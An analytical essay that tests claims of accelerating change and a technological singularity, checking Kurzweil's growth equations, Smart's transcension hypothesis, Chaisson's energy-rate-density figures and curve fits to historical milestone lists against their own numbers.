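The case for a higher value is that inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, an algorithm that halves the work, a processor design that doubles the calculations from each transistor and a circuit that doubles the transistors on a chip together give an eightfold gain. Kurzweil agrees, so he calls his assumption that V is proportional to W conservative. Moravec first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplied computing power by a fixed factor. He then decided that this was too optimistic, because much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a growing store of knowledge uses up computing power.

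Results may also get harder to find. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, according to which the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of the investment in science. Exponentially growing budgets would then produce important findings at a constant rate. People who study AI now also ask whether feedback can outweigh diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that it could once AI systems do AI research themselves.

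Kurzweil considered powers above 1 in the 2005 appendix and rejected them, because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. According to Sandberg, some economists choose their growth equations for the same reason, which he thinks is a mistake. The population curve of 1960 supports him, since it fitted the data for a few centuries before it failed. Because infinite knowledge is impossible, a hyperbola must break down at some point, but this doesn't help us determine the value of *a* today. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* argues that Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones is a hyperbola, which he mistook for an exponential.

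His positive argument for the double exponential comes from networks. If n people use the internet, he reasons, its value to each of them grows with the logarithm of n, so its total value grows as n × log n. He carries this over to knowledge:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

His printed solution, exp(e^t), isn't quite right. It solves the equation without the first W on the right-hand side. Moravec had already given the correct solution for a starting value of 1, exp(e^t − 1). The slip is harmless because both are double exponentials.

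Applying estimates of a network's value to the growth of knowledge is more doubtful. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, estimated that a network's value is proportional to n², and putting W², the square of the stock of knowledge, into the growth equation gives infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil thinks Metcalfe's estimate is too high, because an internet of twice the size isn't worth twice as much to him. That is reasonable as a point about users, but it doesn't establish how quickly a stock of knowledge produces more knowledge, and the equation's forecast depends on that rate.

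The form of the feedback can matter much more than the size of the budget. In a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, machines already have near-human ability, money buys more of them, and a larger research community of humans and machines makes the cost of computing fall faster. Sandberg calculates that with a fixed yearly budget, the model reaches infinity in under five years if the first year's money buys machines equal to the entire existing community, and in about 21 years with a hundredth of that money. Kurzweil's model never reaches infinity, even though its spending grows exponentially.

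### What changed in 2005 and 2024

The 2005 book set out the six epochs, while the 2001 essay had only a shorter sequence of cells, DNA, a tool-making species and a coming hybrid of biological and machine thinking. The appendix corrected the model but kept the fitted formula. Kurzweil halved his main estimate of the brain's capacity to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he considered enough to reproduce what each region does, and added an estimate of 10¹⁹ for simulating every connection in detail. The halving moved the predicted date by less than a year, and he left it at 2023. He also lowered his estimate of the twentieth century's progress from 25 years' worth to about 20.

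In the 2024 book, Kurzweil states the law more narrowly, writing that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He keeps the epochs and places humanity in the fourth. He expects the fifth to begin when a machine passes the Turing test by conversing in text so well that people can't tell it from a human. He now places the start of the curve's steep part in the early 2020s instead of around 2005, as one would expect if where the curve seems to bend depends on the chart's scale.

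Kurzweil's largest change is to his claim about the acceleration itself. In 2001 and 2005 he said that computing power per dollar was doubling every year and that the doubling time was still shrinking. In 2024 he gave a doubling time of about sixteen months, which agrees with his estimate that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. He describes the trend since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart. This is the ordinary exponential growth of his first two equations, without the second level of growth. He had added spending to his model to explain that second level.

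## Why would each epoch need less space, time, energy and matter per computation?

Kurzweil's equations describe how much computation a dollar buys, but prices can fall for reasons that have little to do with physics, such as bigger factories or cheaper labour. A claim about space, time, energy and matter needs a physical reason. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that competition provides one, because it favours whoever gets the same result with fewer resources. Smart (2009) goes further in *Evo Devo Universe?*, treating the universe as something that develops, much as an embryo does, with ever denser computing as a normal stage of its growth.

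### Doing more with less

Buckminster Fuller was writing about "ephemeralization" by 1938. He defined it as doing more with less weight, time and energy. Smart quotes this definition in his chapter of the NASA collection *Cosmos and Culture* (Dick and Lupisella, 2009).

Heylighen explains that this should happen because organisms, firms and machines all need matter, energy and time, which are scarce. Trial and error turns up new methods, and a competitor who gets the same result from less can do more and depends less on favourable conditions. This advantage holds whether the competition is to build cars or to win religious converts, so rivals must copy the more efficient method or drop out. Efficiency then rises for as long as new variants keep appearing and the less successful ones keep disappearing. Gains in efficiency also speed up further gains, since people who need less effort for production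 have more left for research.

He also describes the process as losing friction. In a row of billiard balls, one good hit may set a dozen moving because each ball passes most of its motion to the next, whereas soft clay balls absorb the blow and stop the chain almost at once. If each step of a process passes on half of what it receives, about a thousandth is left after ten steps, compared with about a third if each step passes on 90 per cent. Modest savings at every step can therefore make long chains of production practical, including the very long ones that produce computer chips.

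The most dramatic gain Heylighen reports is in sending information, which he says became about 100 billion times faster in 200 years. A courier who took a month to deliver a letter of 10,000 bytes achieved 0.03 bits a second, a telegraph operator managed about 3, and optical cables carry billions. But the courier's rate is for a single letter. A courier carrying a thousand such letters would have achieved 30 bits a second, more than the telegraph operator. The gain is still enormous, though speed doesn't show how much energy or material each bit took.

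Competition rewards a low total cost, which a design can achieve by using more of one resource to save another. Concorde saved its passengers hours by burning far more fuel per person than a slower jet. Chip designers face a similar choice, because a processor usually uses more energy per operation when it runs faster. Where energy is cheap and customers are impatient, the faster, less efficient machine can win. Heylighen gives a good reason to expect progress in general, but no reason to expect the space, time, energy and matter needed per computation to all decrease together.

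His argument also works best for things that compete. Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, he extends selection to any system whose changes aren't fully reversible, since such a system leaves its unstable states and settles in stable ones. That would include stars and galaxies. But a system can be very stable without computing efficiently, or computing anything useful at all, as a boulder shows.

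### STEM compression

Smart extends Fuller's idea back to the beginning of the universe. His claim covers only the most complex systems of each period, so bacteria can stay as they are while brains and computers become more efficient.

In Dick and Lupisella, he traces how the newest developments occur in smaller and smaller regions. They start with matter spread through the whole early universe and move to galaxies, to stars within them, to planets around some of those stars, to the thin living layer on the surface of at least one planet, to cities within that layer, and soon to intelligent machines.

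The systems themselves don't shrink at every step, as these rough sizes show.

| System | Typical width |
|---|---|
| Galaxy | 10²¹ metres |
| Planet | 10⁷ metres |
| Cell | 0.00001 metres |
| Human brain | 0.15 metres |
| City | 30,000 metres |
| Chip | 0.02 metres |

A brain is far larger than a cell, and a city is far larger than a brain. Smart can answer that he means the region where new things happen, and cities do occupy only part of the living layer. But much of that shrinkage comes from how he built the list, because a part is always smaller than the whole. A chip also depends on mines, factories and cables all over the planet, so its region is small only if we leave those out.

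As evidence that later epochs need less time per computation, Smart cites the quickening pace of milestones and the speed of signals. He says signals travel between nerve cells at about 150 kilometres an hour, while electronic signals travel at the speed of light, roughly ten million times faster. As evidence that later epochs need less matter, he cites the tight folding of DNA inside cells and the miniaturisation of chips.

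Smart's account of energy comes closest to a physical mechanism. Nuclear forces hold atomic nuclei together, weaker electrical forces join atoms into molecules, and still weaker ones stick cells to each other. Brains store information by adjusting the connections between cells, and chips store it by moving electrons. Smart argues that each new kind of system works with weaker bonds, which take less energy to rearrange. But the strength of a single bond doesn't determine how much energy a computation uses. A transistor moves many electrons at once, and switching it takes many times the energy needed to break one chemical bond.

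STEM compression combines efficiency, the resources one computation uses, with density, how much happens in a given space or mass. Suppose an old machine fills a litre, draws 10 watts and performs 10 operations a second. Its replacement also fills a litre, but draws 100 watts and performs 1,000 operations a second. Energy per operation has fallen from 1 joule to 0.1, so the new machine is ten times as efficient. It does a hundred times as much computing in the same litre, but it also draws ten times as much power and produces ten times as much heat that its owner has to remove. Someone who wants less energy per computation will welcome the gain in efficiency but might not want the extra heat.

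### The universe as a growing organism

Competition doesn't imply any particular end point, but Smart believes there is one. He takes this idea from evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo", which studies how evolution changes the growth of organisms and how growth limits evolution. Identical twins have different fingerprints but similar faces and bodies, and they mature at similar rates. Smart calls the unpredictable differences evolutionary and the predictable similarities developmental. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that about 95 per cent of what happens in a complex system is unpredictable. He thinks STEM compression belongs to the predictable remainder, so planets like Earth would reach it by many different routes.

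An embryo develops predictably because its genes come from a long line of ancestors that survived. For the universe to develop predictably in the same way, it would need ancestors too. Smart borrows this idea from the physicist Lee Smolin, who proposed in the 1990s that black holes give birth to new universes with slightly different physical constants. Universes that form many black holes would leave the most descendants, so after many generations a typical universe would form many. Smart adds that intelligence may help a universe reproduce, much as it helps animals.

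Smart calls the framework "speculative philosophy and systems theory" to distinguish it from the biology. He also calls it a "just so" story that readers should treat with caution until someone can test it.

His caution is right, because biologists learned which parts of development are predictable by watching many embryos, while astronomers have only one universe to study and know of only one planet with life. The best support for Smart's analogy is convergent evolution, in which separate lines of animals evolve similar eyes or fins. This shows that physics limits what can work well, but not that animals with eyes tend to end up building computers or that universes descend from other universes.

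In a later essay for the website Centauri Dreams, Smart argued that development becomes more reliable as it goes on, because adults fail less often than fertilised eggs. A reader objected that this might be survivorship bias, since embryos with serious defects die early and leave only the sound ones to observe. Smart replied that a mature organism's regulation also keeps it stable. The objection is stronger for planets than for embryos, because people can look back only on a history that produced people, and would see an unbroken rise towards intelligence however unlikely it had been.

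### Energy per gram

Smart relies on Chaisson's numbers for energy, although they aren't counts of computations. *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson, 2012) measures complexity by energy rate density, the flow of energy per gram. The unit is ergs per second per gram, and 10,000 of these equal one watt per kilogram.

Chaisson prefers energy to information because he can measure it in anything. Gene counts and amounts of DNA rank species oddly. According to Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, an apple has about 57,000 genes and a human about 22,300, while a lungfish has some forty times as much DNA as a human. He can also use energy to put a star and a cell on one chart without deciding what either computes.

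| System | Ergs per second per gram | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Most energy-intensive plants | 10,000 | 1 |
| Animals | 3,000 to 100,000 | 0.3 to 10 |
| Human body | 20,000 | 2 |
| Human brain | 150,000 | 15 |
| Human society | 500,000 | 50 |
| Modern fighter jet | 82,000,000 | 8,200 |

The Sun produces far less power per kilogram than a leaf uses. It gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, but its mass is 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so each kilogram accounts for only about 0.0002 watts.

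Chaisson thinks that selection favours systems with a suitable flow of energy, since too little starves a system and too much destroys it. Heylighen emphasises using less energy. They can both be right, because cars can become more powerful for their weight while using less energy per journey. By Chaisson's figures, American cars had about 50% more power for their weight in 2004 than in 1978, and Heylighen notes that cars came to use much less fuel over the past half-century.

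For a computer, the relation is exact:

power per gram = (operations per second per gram) × (energy per operation)

If operations per gram rise faster than energy per operation falls, power per gram goes up even though each computation uses less energy. Chaisson gives the weight and power of ENIAC, a room-sized American computer of the 1940s, and of a laptop from about 2012. ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions a second. For the laptop, the table uses an assumed round figure of ten billion simple operations a second.

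| | ENIAC | Laptop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second per kilogram | 0.65 | 4.5 billion | up 7 billion times |
| Energy per operation | 10 joules | 6 billionths of a joule | down 1.7 billion times |
| Watts per kilogram | 6.5 | 27 | up about 4 times |

Energy rate density barely reflects gains in computing efficiency. It rose about fourfold over a period in which computing became more than a billion times as efficient. In Chaisson's series, it even fell between the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s and the desktop machines of 1990, although computing advanced over that time. His chart therefore can't show that each epoch needs fewer resources per computation.

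The measure may also be a poor guide to complexity. A 50-gram candle burns at about 75 watts, or 1,500 watts per kilogram, a hundred times the figure for the brain. If Chaisson replied that he compares only organised systems, he would need some other way to identify them. He does warn that a high value is not a sign of intelligence, and fighter jets have higher values than every computer on his list.

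### Where does a computer end?

Smart treats energy rate density as something close to a rate of learning. He writes in Dick and Lupisella that electronic computers exceed human culture on this measure about ten-million-fold. His accompanying table, from a 2001 book by Chaisson, gives much smaller ratios. It lists 10¹¹ ergs per second per gram for a Pentium II, a processor of the late 1990s, against 5 × 10⁵ for society and 1.5 × 10⁵ for the brain. The processor exceeds society 200,000-fold and the brain about 670,000-fold. Reaching ten million requires using the 10¹² that Smart expects of future self-improving computers and rounding society down to 10⁵.

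In 2012, Chaisson called brains, society and technical devices "numerically comparable". By then he was weighing whole machines, and the answer depends almost entirely on how much of the computer is weighed. The second row below assumes that a Pentium II drew about 30 watts and that its silicon chip weighed about 0.3 grams.

| What counts as the computer | Watts per kilogram | Compared with a brain |
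|---|---|---|
| Pentium II, by the value in Smart's table | 10,000,000 | 670,000 times |
| Pentium II, all of its silicon | 100,000 | 6,700 times |
| Whole laptop, 60 watts and 2.2 kilograms | 27 | 1.8 times |

At 30 watts, the value in the first row implies a mass of about 3 milligrams, a hundredth of the silicon's mass. Perhaps it counts only the thin layer that holds the transistors. That layer does the switching, but it would melt without the rest of the chip and could not work without a power supply. A comparison that counts so little of the computer should also count only part of the brain. Water makes up about 80 per cent of a living brain, and leaving it out would multiply the brain's figure by five.

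The estimated speed-up depends heavily on which figure is used for computers. Smart suggests that computers running ten million times faster might repeat 500 million years of animal evolution in as little as 50 years. With the 200,000-fold ratio from his table, the same calculation gives 2,500 years. A whole laptop has a lower energy rate density than society, so using its figure gives no speed-up.

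Chaisson's value for society also depends on what he counts as part of society. He divides the power that civilisation uses, about 18 trillion watts, by the mass of people's bodies alone, although most of that power runs machines, heats buildings and moves vehicles. Buildings, roads and machines together weigh roughly a trillion tonnes. Including them lowers the value from 50 watts per kilogram to about 0.02, roughly a thousandth of the brain's figure.

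### Why Smart expects intelligence to end in black holes

If the leading systems keep getting denser, they must eventually reach a limit, because enough matter in a small enough space collapses into a black hole. In *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart argues that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into ever smaller and denser computing until it reaches a black-hole-like state and leaves the visible universe.

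Signal delay is one reason to stay compact. Light crosses a distance equal to the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds, which people don't notice, but a mind running ten million times faster than ours would experience it as a five-day wait. A signal from the nearest star takes about four years, which would seem like 40 million years to such a mind. Smart also relies on a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a computer as dense as a black hole would take about as long to send a bit across itself as to change one.

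A black hole also slows nearby clocks relative to distant ones, so a civilisation close to it would see the rest of the universe speed up. It could collect whatever was left to learn in very little of its own time. Smart expects the outside universe to have become dull by then. He cites an estimate by the astronomer Martin Harwit, which implies that astronomers will have found nearly every kind of cosmic phenomenon by about 2200.

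Civilisations inside black holes could also meet if the black holes merge. The Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours should merge within 50 to 100 billion years, and their black holes might merge too. The wait would pass quickly for anyone inside one. Smart thinks the civilisations would then compare what they had learned, compete and cooperate, and perhaps shape a new universe of the kind Smolin described. This process might start soon, since Smart takes other physicists' estimates to suggest that computing could reach its physical limits within hundreds of years.

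In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence spreads outward, which Smart thinks gets the direction of development exactly wrong. Both assume that each computation will need fewer resources, but they disagree about what will be scarce. An advanced civilisation that mainly lacks matter and energy has a reason to spread, while one that mainly lacks quick communication has a reason to stay small. We can't tell from the past trend of computing which shortage will matter more, and a civilisation could keep a dense centre while sending machines to the stars.

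### What astronomers should see

Smart offers transcension as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a galaxy with so many planets shows no sign of other civilisations. On his account, they have gone inward. *The transcension hypothesis* lists observations that could support or damage the idea:

- Radio, television and radar signals that leak from young civilisations should always stop once machine intelligence takes over there.
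- Signs of the planets themselves and their atmospheres should later vanish too.
- Planets with signs of life should be much rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable zone, where civilisations are older and have already left.

In Dick and Lupisella, he also suggests, though he considers it less likely, that very compact objects with the mass of a planet or star might be travelling towards the centre of the galaxy to meet there. Astronomers could look for them by observing how their gravity bends light.

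Astronomers have not confirmed any signals so far, so they can't watch one stop. If they did see one stop, there would be other explanations, such as the civilisation having destroyed itself or moved its broadcasts into cables. A shortage of living planets near the galactic centre would also be ambiguous, because exploding stars are more common there and could have killed any life on those planets.

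The disappearance of a planet would be stronger evidence. An Earth that became a black hole would be less than two centimetres across, too small to dim its star noticeably when it passed in front, but its mass would still make the star wobble. A planet that stopped blocking light but kept pulling on its star would be hard to explain in any ordinary way. Even then, astronomers would have to rule out a slow tilt in the planet's orbit.

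### Problems with the inward path

Time compression, meaning more computation per second, is part of the trend that is supposed to lead to transcension, but the last step reverses it. To an outside observer, a computer beside a black hole slows down, and at the edge it seems to stop. Smart accepts this, and writes that a black hole is the last place to be for anyone who still wants to create things in the universe. His case therefore depends on civilisations having little left to do outside. People often tire of a subject, but it is a large assumption that every civilisation will lose interest in everything outside the black hole.

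The trend in density is also much weaker than the word "compression" suggests. Brain tissue has a density of about 1 gram per cubic centimetre, silicon 2.3, and the Earth 5.5 on average. Silicon chips are therefore only a little more than twice as dense as brains, whereas an Earth-mass black hole has a density of about 2 × 10²⁷ grams per cubic centimetre. Engineers have fitted more computing into ordinary matter by arranging it better, which is not evidence that they could compress it to a black hole's density.

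No one knows whether anything could go on computing inside a black hole. Smart hopes that structures much smaller than atoms might survive the fall, citing a 1987 speculation by Stephen Hawking, but engineers can't build such structures now. Smart himself describes the black hole as a jail that a civilisation has chosen. Once inside, the civilisation could never send a result back out, so it couldn't test the journey first.

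Transcension explains the silence of the galaxy only if almost every civilisation does it. A civilisation spreading at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age, so a single persistent exception could fill it. Smart regards civilisations that don't transcend as developmental failures and expects them to be very rare. He adds that the others wouldn't send messages or probes before transcending, because one-way messages would make the receivers more alike and leave civilisations less to learn from each other.

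Humans have already broken that rule. In his Centauri Dreams essay, Smart recalls the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who from 1999 used a radio telescope in Ukraine to send greetings to nearby stars without asking anyone's permission. The hypothesis allows for brief broadcasts by young civilisations. But one scientist with a large dish was enough to send these greetings, and a much more capable civilisation would have to prevent every such broadcast for millions of years.

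### Chaisson's calmer reading

Smart and Chaisson draw different conclusions from the same rising curve of energy rate density. In Dick and Lupisella, Smart notes that the curve is almost vertical today and infers that some universally important transition lies just ahead. As with Kurzweil's "knee", much of that steepness comes from the scale of the chart. If 14 billion years fill 14 centimetres, the last million years take up a hundredth of a millimetre.

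Chaisson also thinks a technological singularity is near, but he means only a major evolutionary milestone, comparable to the first stars and galaxies, the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms and the beginning of language. He thinks it inevitable that something more complex will eventually replace humanity as the most complex system known. He finds no purpose or direction in the record, and so no reason to expect it to end in black holes. He also doesn't think his data can show whether people will merge with their machines, lose control of them or live alongside them.

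His comparison is a useful check on the idea that cosmic history has been leading up to our own century. It is less reassuring for people alive now, since a change can be routine for the universe and still be a disaster for one species. Chaisson acknowledges that the transition may be central, and even threatening, to those on Earth.

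## Do the milestones of history converge on a date?

Several authors have fitted curves to lists of major events, from the first stars to the internet, and found that the events crowd together towards a date, with estimates ranging from 2004 to 2058. The curves fit very closely, but such a list would show much the same pattern if people remembered the recent past in more detail than the distant past.

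### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kurzweil's main evidence that all the epochs lie on one accelerating trend is a chart in his 2005 book. Each point is an event, such as the first mammals or the invention of printing. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. When both axes are logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil's source note, *Countdown to Singularity*, cites papers on fossils and early humans for most of the events, and an encyclopedia and a museum's computer timeline for recent technology.

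The line is straight because the wait between one event and the next is always a similar fraction of the earlier event's age. The examples below come from another list, by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, which Kurzweil plotted in the same way.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Wait for the next milestone | Wait as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
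| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 46% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance and printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Across the list, the share varies from about 35 to 90 per cent. It cannot exceed 100 per cent, because the next event has already happened, and it can be very small only if two events are very close together relative to their age. On axes that cover a factor of more than a billion, the difference between 35 and 90 per cent is barely visible, so almost any list of well-spaced events would look like a straight line.

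Kurzweil's chart stops in the 1970s. In the Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that a line shouldn't be extended on a chart with a logarithmic time axis, which can't run into the future anyway. He repeated this in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), adding that the chart is meant to show only that evolution and technology have sped up. He accepts extending a straight line only if the time axis is linear.

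But Andrey Korotayev points out in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* that on a linear time axis these milestones form a curve that plunges as it nears the present, not a straight line. By Kurzweil's own rule, the chart can't supply a date, so his forecast of a singularity in 2045 has to rest on other trends.

### How Modis made his list

Modis rejects the conclusion Kurzweil drew from his data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he says he gathered fifteen timelines containing 302 events, counted how many fell in each period and took the peaks as 28 "canonical" milestones. They run from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which together form the last milestone and which he dates to 1995.

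His periods are logarithmic, so older periods are longer and distant events merge more easily than recent ones. The sixth milestone combines the Cambrian explosion with the first reptiles, which appeared more than 200 million years later, while the last two milestones are 45 years apart. Averaging within clusters also distorts some dates. For example, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is dated about ten million years too late because it shares a milestone with the first primates.

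Modis acknowledges other weaknesses. Only twelve of the fifteen timelines were independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied one without dates, so Modis added the dates himself, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

To measure change, Modis assumed that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He also assumed that all the milestones are equally important. The change that a milestone brings is then

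change = constant / years until the next milestone

With the constant set to 1, the milestone of 1950 scores 1/45, or about 0.022, and writing scores 1/2,470, or about 0.0004. Modis calls this quantity complexity, but it is calculated only from the dates of the events and uses no other information about cells, cities or machines. Adding the personal computer to the list at 1975 would raise the score of the 1950 milestone from 0.022 to 0.04, although nothing about DNA or nuclear energy would have changed.

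### An S-curve or an exponential?

Modis plotted change against each milestone's position in the list, from 1 to 28, and fitted two curves to the data. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the last, so each gap is less than half as long as the one before. Plotted against calendar years, the same trend is a hyperbola, which helps to explain why different authors give it different names. Modis calculated that, on this curve, a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022 and change would become infinite within another year.

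On the S-curve, change peaks in the 1990s and then declines as gradually as it rose. The two curves give very different dates for the next five milestones.

| Milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis prefers the S-curve because he thinks all natural growth eventually meets a limit. It also fits slightly better, though he calls that a weak argument. The disagreement is most visible in the last gap, where the exponential puts the milestone after 1950 at around 1979, but the next one on Modis's list is in 1995. If the personal computer counts as a separate milestone in the late 1970s, there is no slowdown, and a claim about the midpoint of cosmic history shouldn't depend on whether that one milestone is included.

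*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) adds an argument from physics. A cup of coffee with cream is easy to describe before stirring, when the cream floats on top, and after, when everything is mixed, but hardest to describe in between. Modis infers that complexity must rise and then fall as disorder increases. This holds for a closed system, but the Earth receives energy from the Sun, and Modis himself describes the world of his milestones as an open system. The analogy also doesn't show that the peak came in the 1990s.

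Modis also reports that none of the five milestones due on the exponential by 2021 had appeared, only many smaller advances that didn't compare with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He made this judgement himself while defending a rival forecast, and another historian might have counted gene editing or large neural networks. But no choice of events could fit a curve that required a milestone every six days by 2022. This refutes the extrapolation, which Kurzweil had already disowned in 2005. Slower acceleration is still possible, and the S-curve isn't confirmed, since a history with no regular pattern could also have produced a quarter-century without a major milestone.

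For 2033, Modis suggests a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a landing on Mars. For 2078, he suggests teleportation or the creation of life. Boyer's timeline had named two future milestones without dates, in which humans first devastate other species and the environment and then disappear. Modis remarks that some scientists might find these more convincing than a singularity.

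### Hyperbolas that end in the 2020s

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. In 2003 he made the acceleration easier to analyse by dividing one year by each gap, which gives a rate of events per year. Korotayev used the same method on both lists and got

Modis's list: y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Panov's list: y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

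where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. In 1829, 200 years before the end date, the first formula gives 2.054/200, or about one milestone a century. In the year 29, it gives about one per thousand years. Two billion years ago, it gives about one per billion years. Since the numerator is close to 2, each new milestone uses up about half of the time that was left.

For Modis's list, the fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would mean that the curve accounts for all the variation. But the same number of dates scattered at random along a logarithmic time scale of the same length would typically score about 0.97, for the same reason that the Countdown chart looked straight. Modis's milestones are more evenly spaced than random dates, partly because his clustering merges events that are close together.

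The end date is much less certain than the curve's general shape. Moving it from 2000 to 2029 changes the age of a 10,000-year-old milestone by only 0.3 per cent, so the early milestones fit either date almost equally well. The choice of date therefore depends on the last few milestones, and estimates from the same lists differ by decades. In *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, Korotayev (2017) dates what he calls the Panov–Diakonov singularity to 2004, with successive intervals shrinking by a factor of 2.67. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) refitted both lists in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*.

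| List | Korotayev's fit | Fit by Bellina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Modis, 28 milestones | 2029 | 2058, give or take 18 years |
| Panov, 20 turning points | 2027 | 2016, give or take 3 years |

Part of the difference for Modis's list arises because Bellina and colleagues mistakenly count his ages back from 2020 instead of 2000, the year he used. This places the discovery of DNA's structure in about 1970. With the correct starting year, their estimate becomes 2038.

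Even the corrected estimate depends heavily on the last milestone, the internet and the human genome, which Modis dated to 1995. Bellina and colleagues divide the last gap, the 45 years from 1950 to 1995, by 0.513, a constant they fitted to the whole list, and get 88 years. Counting 88 years from 1950 puts the singularity in 2038. If Modis had dated the milestone to 2000, which would be just as reasonable, the same calculation would give 2047. If he had left it out, the last gap would run from 1900 to 1950 and the singularity would have come in about 1997.

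Bellina and colleagues also propose a reason for the acceleration: new things arise from combinations of existing ones. With two parts there is one possible pair, with four there are six, and larger combinations multiply faster still. In their model, each milestone makes further milestones arrive about 1.67 times as fast:

dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M

Here M is the number of milestones so far, ν sets the time scale and α is 0.67 for Modis's list. The idea is plausible for inventions, since a printing press combines older devices. It makes less sense for a list that begins with stars and includes the fall of Rome, because later milestones don't combine these.

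They argue that the infinity comes from treating milestones as a smooth flow, although real ones arrive one at a time. Their step-by-step version puts the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of which is after their singularity date of 2058. But each gap is still about two-thirds as long as the one before: 45 years, then 30, then 20. An endless series of such gaps adds up to 133 years, so the procedure postpones the infinity to about 2103 instead of removing it. Counting from 2000 would make all these dates 20 years earlier. A version that advances in equal steps of time stays finite.

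Korotayev thinks 2029 marks a turning point after which global development will slow down rather than explode, as population growth slowed when it left von Foerster's hyperbola. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, also expects the trend to break. Bellina and colleagues accept that finite resources may slow growth, but they point out that the fitted equation contains no such limit. The equation therefore can't be used to predict when a slowdown will come.

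### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern without fitting a curve. In his essay *2006*, from that year, he started from a convergence date of about 2040 and counted back in 80-year lifetimes: one, two, four, eight and so on. He found a major change near each of these points.

| Years before 2040 | Approximate date | Events he lists |
|---|---|---|
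| 40,960 | 38,900 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 20,480 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 10,240 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture |
| 5,120 | 3100 BCE | Writing |
| 2,560 | 500 BCE | Greek democracy and science |
| 1,280 | 760 | Printing in China |
| 640 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, Reformation |
| 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity |
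| 80 | 1960 | Spacecraft, commercial computers |
| 40 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

The next points are 2020 and 2030. For 2030, he asks whether self-improving programs will by then have started a runaway evolution of "superminds".

He allows an error of about 10 per cent on each date. Windows of that size cover nearly 30 per cent of the logarithmic time scale, and some of his events still fall outside them. For example, the window around 1400 runs from 1336 to 1464, but the Mongol Empire was largest in the late thirteenth century and the Reformation began in 1517.

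Important events are also easy to find between his points. A series halfway between them on the logarithmic scale runs 1135, 1588, 1814, 1927 and 1983. Those dates fall near Europe's first universities, the new astronomy of Copernicus and Galileo, the first steam locomotives, quantum mechanics and the adoption of the internet's common protocol. The intervals in this series also halve, and its dates also converge on 2040.

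Schmidhuber asks readers to take his list "with a grain of salt". He was born in 1963 and wants to see the convergence, so he may have noticed patterns that suited him. He also suggests that people and history books may give equal space to longer and longer periods the further back those periods are. In that case, history would always seem to accelerate towards the reader's own time.

### Why any list may seem to speed up

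Suppose equally important events happen at a steady rate forever. Writers in three different centuries each list the events they remember: one from a year ago, one from 10 years ago, one from 100 years ago, and one from 1,000 years ago.

| Year of writing | Dates on the list | Gaps in years | Gaps converge on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | About 200 BCE, 700, 790, 799 | 900, 90, 9 | 800 |
| 1800 | 800, 1700, 1790, 1799 | 900, 90, 9 | 1800 |
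| 2000 | 1000, 1900, 1990, 1999 | 900, 90, 9 | 2000 |

Each gap is a tenth of the one before. If the series continued, the gaps would add up to exactly 1,000 years and bring each writer to the present day. All three would conclude that history was about to reach a climax, although nothing had sped up.

Modis considers the same possibility in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. He concludes that fading memory alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern" of the milestones he had compiled.

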